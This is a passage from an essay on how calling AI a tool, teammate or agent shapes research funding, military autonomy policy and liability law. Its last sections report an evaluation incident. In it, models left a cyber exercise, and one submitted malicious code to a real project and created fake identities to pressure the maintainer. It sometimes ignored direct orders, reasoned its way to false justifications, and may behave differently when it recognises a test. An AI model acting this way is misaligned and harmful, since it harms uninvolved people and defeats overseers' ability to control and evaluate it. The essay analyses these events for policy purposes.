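Human analogies have also been very productive, as Ibrahim and Cheng accept. Asking models to work through a problem in steps, as a teacher might ask a pupil, made them better at complex tasks. Training on human preferences made them more useful. People wrote the text that models learn from, so human behaviour is a reasonable first guess at how they will behave. Reasoning in words also has a safety advantage over reasoning in internal numbers because people can read it, even if it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

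Ibrahim and Cheng want researchers to use other approaches alongside human analogies. A newer overview, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), adds that comparing a model to a machine or a library instead of a human brings in new assumptions. For example, someone who thinks of a model as a library may not expect it to make up a book.

### What teaming researchers study

Reviews of research on human-AI teams are another place to look for the influence of a description. In *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) sorted 104 studies from 2015 to 2025 by main topic. Performance was the most common, with 24 studies, followed by trust with 15 and explanations with 13. Eight studies were about autonomy, meaning how people and machines divide control. Ethics, which included responsibility and harm, came last with five. None of the nine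 topics was specifically about whether the machine was pursuing the right goal.

Kargarnovin and colleagues searched for papers on human-AI "teaming" or "collaboration". Researchers who study machines with the wrong goal usually describe their work as AI safety or alignment, so this search would miss most of it. The review shows that the two subjects have separate literatures. This could be because thinking of machines as teammates draws attention away from their goals, or because different people were interested in different problems from the start.

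The team vocabulary did not shift the field from engineering to psychology. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, a review that mapped the literature as a network, found five clusters of research, four of which focused on technology and had their roots in engineering.

The label is also a poor guide to what happened in an experiment. For *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026), Shi, Wang and colleagues read 86 papers on human-AI teaming and related subjects in full. In 27 of them, one person worked with one AI system, yet 14 of those 27 still used terms such as "teamwork" or "coordination" for their results. In one study, doctors reviewed videos of possible tumours with and without advice from an AI system. In another, doctors and nurses worked together with an AI agent in a simulated intensive care unit. A reviewer who combined the two as evidence on clinical teamwork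 would be mixing a study of advice with a study of a team.

This supports the view that some researchers adopt a fashionable label without otherwise changing their work. It does not show how common this is, because Shi and colleagues chose a varied set of papers instead of a random sample.

Funding is harder to trace because neither Shi and colleagues nor Kargarnovin and colleagues classified studies by funder. Kargarnovin and colleagues placed 12% of their studies in aviation, the military and defense, and 19% in gaming, but an experiment's setting does not show who funded it. DARPA, for example, paid for the Minecraft studies.

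*Contemporary Research Trends in Response Robotics* (2021), a study from a neighbouring field, counted publications by funder at leading robotics institutions from 1991 to 2020. It credited 112 to the Office of Naval Research, 75 to DARPA and 44 to the Army Research Laboratory. A similar count for human-AI teaming would show how much that field depends on defense money, but not whether the money changed the questions researchers asked.

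### Randomising the wording of a call

A funder could test the effect of its wording with an experiment. Suppose DARPA wants software that helps officers choose convoy routes. It could write three versions of the call with the same task, budget and selection rules, one describing the software as a decision tool, one as a teammate and one as an agent. It would then randomly choose one version for everyone at each university, because colleagues would probably discuss the call with each other.

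The experiment need not waste research money. DARPA asked for short abstracts before full proposals in both of its March 2019 calls. It could compare abstracts like these, then let everyone compete under the same final wording. Independent readers would see the abstracts with the three labels removed and record whether each group planned to measure trust, compare the software with a good map, or test what the software does when its objective differs from the officer's.

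If 20% of groups would propose testing the software's objective after reading "tool" and 40% after reading "agent", DARPA would need about 80 abstracts for each version of the call to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if groups at the same university tend to propose similar work. Applicants might also write what they think the funder wants and then do the research they had already planned, so someone should later compare the winners' new papers with their earlier ones.

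Without a funder's help, researchers could use the reissued calls that Widder and colleagues found. They would look for a programme that the Pentagon reworded without changing the task, and compare it with a similar programme whose wording stayed the same. Suppose the share of funded projects that measure trust rises from 20% to 50% in the reworded programme and from 20% to 35% in the other. The rewording could then explain 15 points of the 30-point rise.

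That estimate would be wrong if the Pentagon changed the wording because the machines in that programme had improved faster. It would also be misleading if the winners already used the new term and had persuaded the Pentagon to adopt it, so the researchers would need to check the winners' earlier papers.

They would also have to read the projects' papers in full. Shi and colleagues ran two language models twice each to sort their 86 papers from titles and abstracts, or from titles alone where they had no abstract. All four runs agreed on the kind of human group involved in 59 papers, but 20 of those answers differed from the ones the researchers reached by reading the full text. Two of the researchers had themselves agreed on only nine of 16 papers before they settled their differences.

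## How the descriptions enter law and military policy

A law has to say who must do what, and the answer depends partly on how lawmakers think of an AI system. If they think of it as a tool, they will write rules for its maker and its user, such as requirements that the product work as advertised and that the user follow the instructions. If they think of it as a teammate, they will want rules about how people and the machine work together, including how long a supervisor gets to reject a recommendation. If they think of it as an agent, they will want to know what it tends to do when nobody is directing it and who is liable for the results.

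### Fifty-five descriptions of AI

In *AI is Like…* (2023), a review for the Institute for Law & AI, Matthijs Maas collected 55 descriptions of AI and noted what each one draws policymakers' attention to. "Tool" suggests questions about reliability and engineering, while "agent" suggests questions about incentives, goals and a gradual loss of human power. "Teammate" is not on the list, and the nearest entry is "companion", which suggests questions about over-trust and deception. Maas does not present the list as complete, but the omission fits the word's history, since talk of teams came mostly from defense researchers and their funders.

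Maas argues that descriptions affect policy at five stages.

| Stage | One of Maas's examples | How much the example shows |
|---|---|---|
| Invention and investment | Soviet science came to treat computers as tools and not as thinking machines | A change in research, but under political pressure |
| Study of a technology's effects | Comparing software code to legal text helped legal scholars to study code | A new group took an interest |
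| Choice of what to regulate | Stress on gruesome injuries helped campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines, but did less for the campaign against "killer robots" | A vivid description can also fail |
| Policy debate | Early debates about nanotechnology borrowed from asbestos and genetically modified organisms | A change in what people worried about, not necessarily in the rules |
| Legislation and court rulings | US courts in the mid-2000s compared search engines to newspaper editorials | A comparison that judges used in real cases |

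The Soviet case comes closest to a test of how calling AI a "tool" rather than an "agent" affects research. In the early 1950s an official campaign condemned cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, as a "bourgeois pseudoscience". Researchers turned to methods of managing large systems instead of trying to build machines that think like people, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987. The campaign did not hold back early work on computers, which the state and the military valued, so a shortage of machines does not obviously explain the shift. But Soviet scientists were responding to an official ideology, which is a much stronger pressure than a fashionable word in a grant call.

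Maas's case studies are most convincing where an institution has formally adopted a description. For over a decade, the US military called the internet and related systems "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land or sea. Maas links this to the military's larger role in cybersecurity and the creation of US Cyber Command. Even in this case, the military may have favored the term because it already wanted that role.

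The AI cases mostly show what would follow if someone accepted a particular comparison. Lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals, and each comparison has different consequences under the laws of war. US law may partly protect a company from liability for what its chatbot writes if the chatbot is like a search engine, but the company may be liable if the chatbot creates its own content. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled on two related cases without settling the question.

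A description has its most direct effect in court, because the category a judge picks determines which rules apply. But a judge may choose the comparison that supports a ruling they already favour. Definitions can also go out of date. Maas cites US export controls of the 1990s, which set limits for "high-performance computers" as if computers would hardly improve. A law that defined an agent by the features of today's products could become outdated in the same way.

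### Human judgment over the use of force

In November 2012, the year of the Defense Science Board's report on autonomy, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the directive categorizes weapons mainly by the human operator's role in choosing and attacking targets. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, whereas the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon selects the targets.

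The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* requires that both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ..." The January 2023 update also lists requirements for realistic testing, compliance with the law of war and consistency with the department's ethical principles for AI.

The directive does not specify how much judgment is appropriate and, as an article in War on the Rocks points out, it bans no type of autonomous weapon. The article also objects to the phrase human "in the loop", which suggests continuous oversight that even existing conventional weapons lack. A commander may exercise judgment before launch by deciding where to send a weapon and what it may attack. For the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, appropriate judgment could mean that a pilot assigns every target, or that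 a commander approves a type of target before take-off, which would leave far more to the software.

The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons. Software that only recommends targets could therefore fall outside it, even if officers nearly always follow the software's advice. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for a wider definition that would treat a whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system.

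The 2023 wording may already be out of date. CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days (by early September) and annual reviews after that. Congress may also turn the standard into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee included it in its draft of the annual defense bill in June, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Senator Mark Kelly has introduced a separate bill on human judgment, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*.

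Another U.S. Senate bill (2026) would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy" and AI as far as practicable, while providing "continuous and rigorous human oversight". These aims will sometimes conflict. A main attraction of autonomous weapons is that they keep working when an enemy jams their radio links, but nobody can continuously oversee a weapon while its link is jammed.

### Does talk of teams hide a loss of control?

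Widder and colleagues argue that the word "team" reassures people that a human is in control while the Pentagon automates more of its decisions. One of the grant calls they collected supports their concern about human control. It offered money for basic research on a network of battlefield devices and asked for "dynamics that exceed human op-tempos", meaning faster than people can operate. A person cannot exercise much judgment over decisions made that quickly.

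Suppose software proposes 60 targets an hour and an officer needs five minutes to check each one properly. The officer can check 12 an hour. The commander could bring in four more officers, slow the software to the officer's pace, or let the officer approve the other 48 at a glance. A human approves every target in all three arrangements, and an official could call any of them human-machine teaming.

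Teaming researchers reasonably reply that a right to say no is of little use to people who can't tell when to use it. In one of the RoboLeader convoy experiments, the number of bad suggestions people accepted depended on what the software told them about its reasons. A rule requiring only human approval would have treated the groups alike, even though they received different explanations. Directive 3000.09 calls for controls that trained operators can readily understand, so someone has to find out which controls meet that requirement.

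Research on teams can help an officer judge a target, but calling a system a teammate can also make it sound safer than it is when the officer has no time to judge. To tell the two cases apart, a legislator could ask how often operators reject bad recommendations when the software runs at the speed it will use in combat. Average speed and operators' trust in the system are not enough to go on, because both can rise while people catch fewer mistakes.

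### Consumer protection and liability

Civilian law distinguishes more clearly between a product and an agent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects US consumers, confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the inquiry had begun that summer and that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The inquiry was still expanding later that month, when Axios reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and made similar demands of people at other AI companies.

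The FTC is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh that injury. Neither test depends on whether a model pursues goals. If a company promises that a safeguard works and it doesn't, the FTC can act without finding out why the model misbehaved. But Anthropic has said that the FTC's inquiry could lead to changes in how it designs its models.

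The draft SAFE AI Act comes much closer to describing AI as an agent. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in Transformer in December 2026. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. On December 4, the bill was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

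The phrase "unintended actions" implies that a model may do something that neither its developer nor its user wanted. The developer would still pay, as with a faulty product, and the machine would have no legal standing of its own. The difference matters most to a stranger harmed by a model. Strangers may have bought nothing and read no advertisement, so a rule about promises to customers offers them limited help. A product liability claim usually requires proof of a defect, which can be hard to provide when nobody fully understands how a model reaches its decisions.

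### A test that reached real people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave seven models a cybersecurity exercise that required them to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs. In ten of them, models took 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

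In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer caught and rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm. The Record reported that this and similar disclosures by AI companies raised questions about liability, disclosure and containment.

An engineer who sees the model as a tool would start with the settings. AISI had given the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, because it wanted to measure the most they could do. It already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. The programmer Simon Willison found the lack of network restrictions the most surprising part of the incident. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the model to believe that no permitted solution existed, but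 models also went out of bounds in some runs with correct instructions.

Someone who sees the model as a team member would ask who was watching it and what the model and the staff had told each other. AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the runs in real time, and its security staff noticed unusual network traffic only afterwards. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that a lack of monitoring was the common failure in this incident and several others. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) noted that the models had not been told to stay off the internet. They had also not been told to avoid manipulating people. AISI said it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

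By the standard of *Ten Challenges*, a machine that could find no permitted route should have told somebody and stopped, so a teaming researcher would want to know whether the model had anyone to tell. The only teamwork during the test was between machines. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

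**The model's dispositions.** A researcher who sees the model as an agent would ask why it attacked and whether it would do so again. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated these questions for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They went back to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. Models on long tasks often continue from a summary of their earlier work, so the researchers edited that summary, inserting up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet connection. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would harm anyone.

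With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and outside the exercise. But with all 16, it still attacked or prepared to attack in each of 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues were concerned that the model did not always obey. But the other 22 runs show that a direct order usually worked where facts about the victim had not. The experiment is therefore evidence of problems both in the model's dispositions and in how AISI instructed it.

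Mythos 5 often justified the attack by stating that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it cited a project file meant for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such assistants too. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid justification, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured models whose conclusions helped them finish their tasks, but they lacked the information about training to check. Their term comes from human psychology. Ibrahim and Cheng's advice to consider role-play would suggest instead that a model that has learned from accounts of hacking contests may keep acting like a contestant.

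### What the investigators pursued

AISI's first report, in August, was mainly about configuration and supervision. In it, AISI promised tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and checks that each task had a permitted solution. AISI also said the agent had pursued its goal persistently and that an alignment analysis would follow.

AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the model's dispositions on October 23. Anthropic wanted to learn what the behaviour revealed about the model's alignment, according to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In its review of other incidents, Anthropic had already identified "biased reasoning" and "recklessness" as recurring problems. AISI (2026) kept the earlier security work separate and insisted that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

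AISI therefore investigated the event under more than one description. It made sense to start with internet access, which AISI could restrict long before it understood the model. It paid the least attention to communication, as teaming researchers use the term. Its live monitoring will let people flag or block an action, but will not give a model a way to ask whether the action is allowed.

The work on dispositions led to new tests. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated exercises and ran eight models through them, six of which sometimes tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the task. AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that the model attacked more often than two earlier OpenAI models. However, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results were fabricated,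 so it might behave differently in a real exercise.

Newer Anthropic models attacked less than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test. They considered that they might be in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs.

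This uncertainty affects any law that regulates what models tend to do. The SAFE AI Act and the two other major proposals in Congress would all set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. A regulator could clear a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Limits on what the model can access and liability for the harm it does would still apply after the test.
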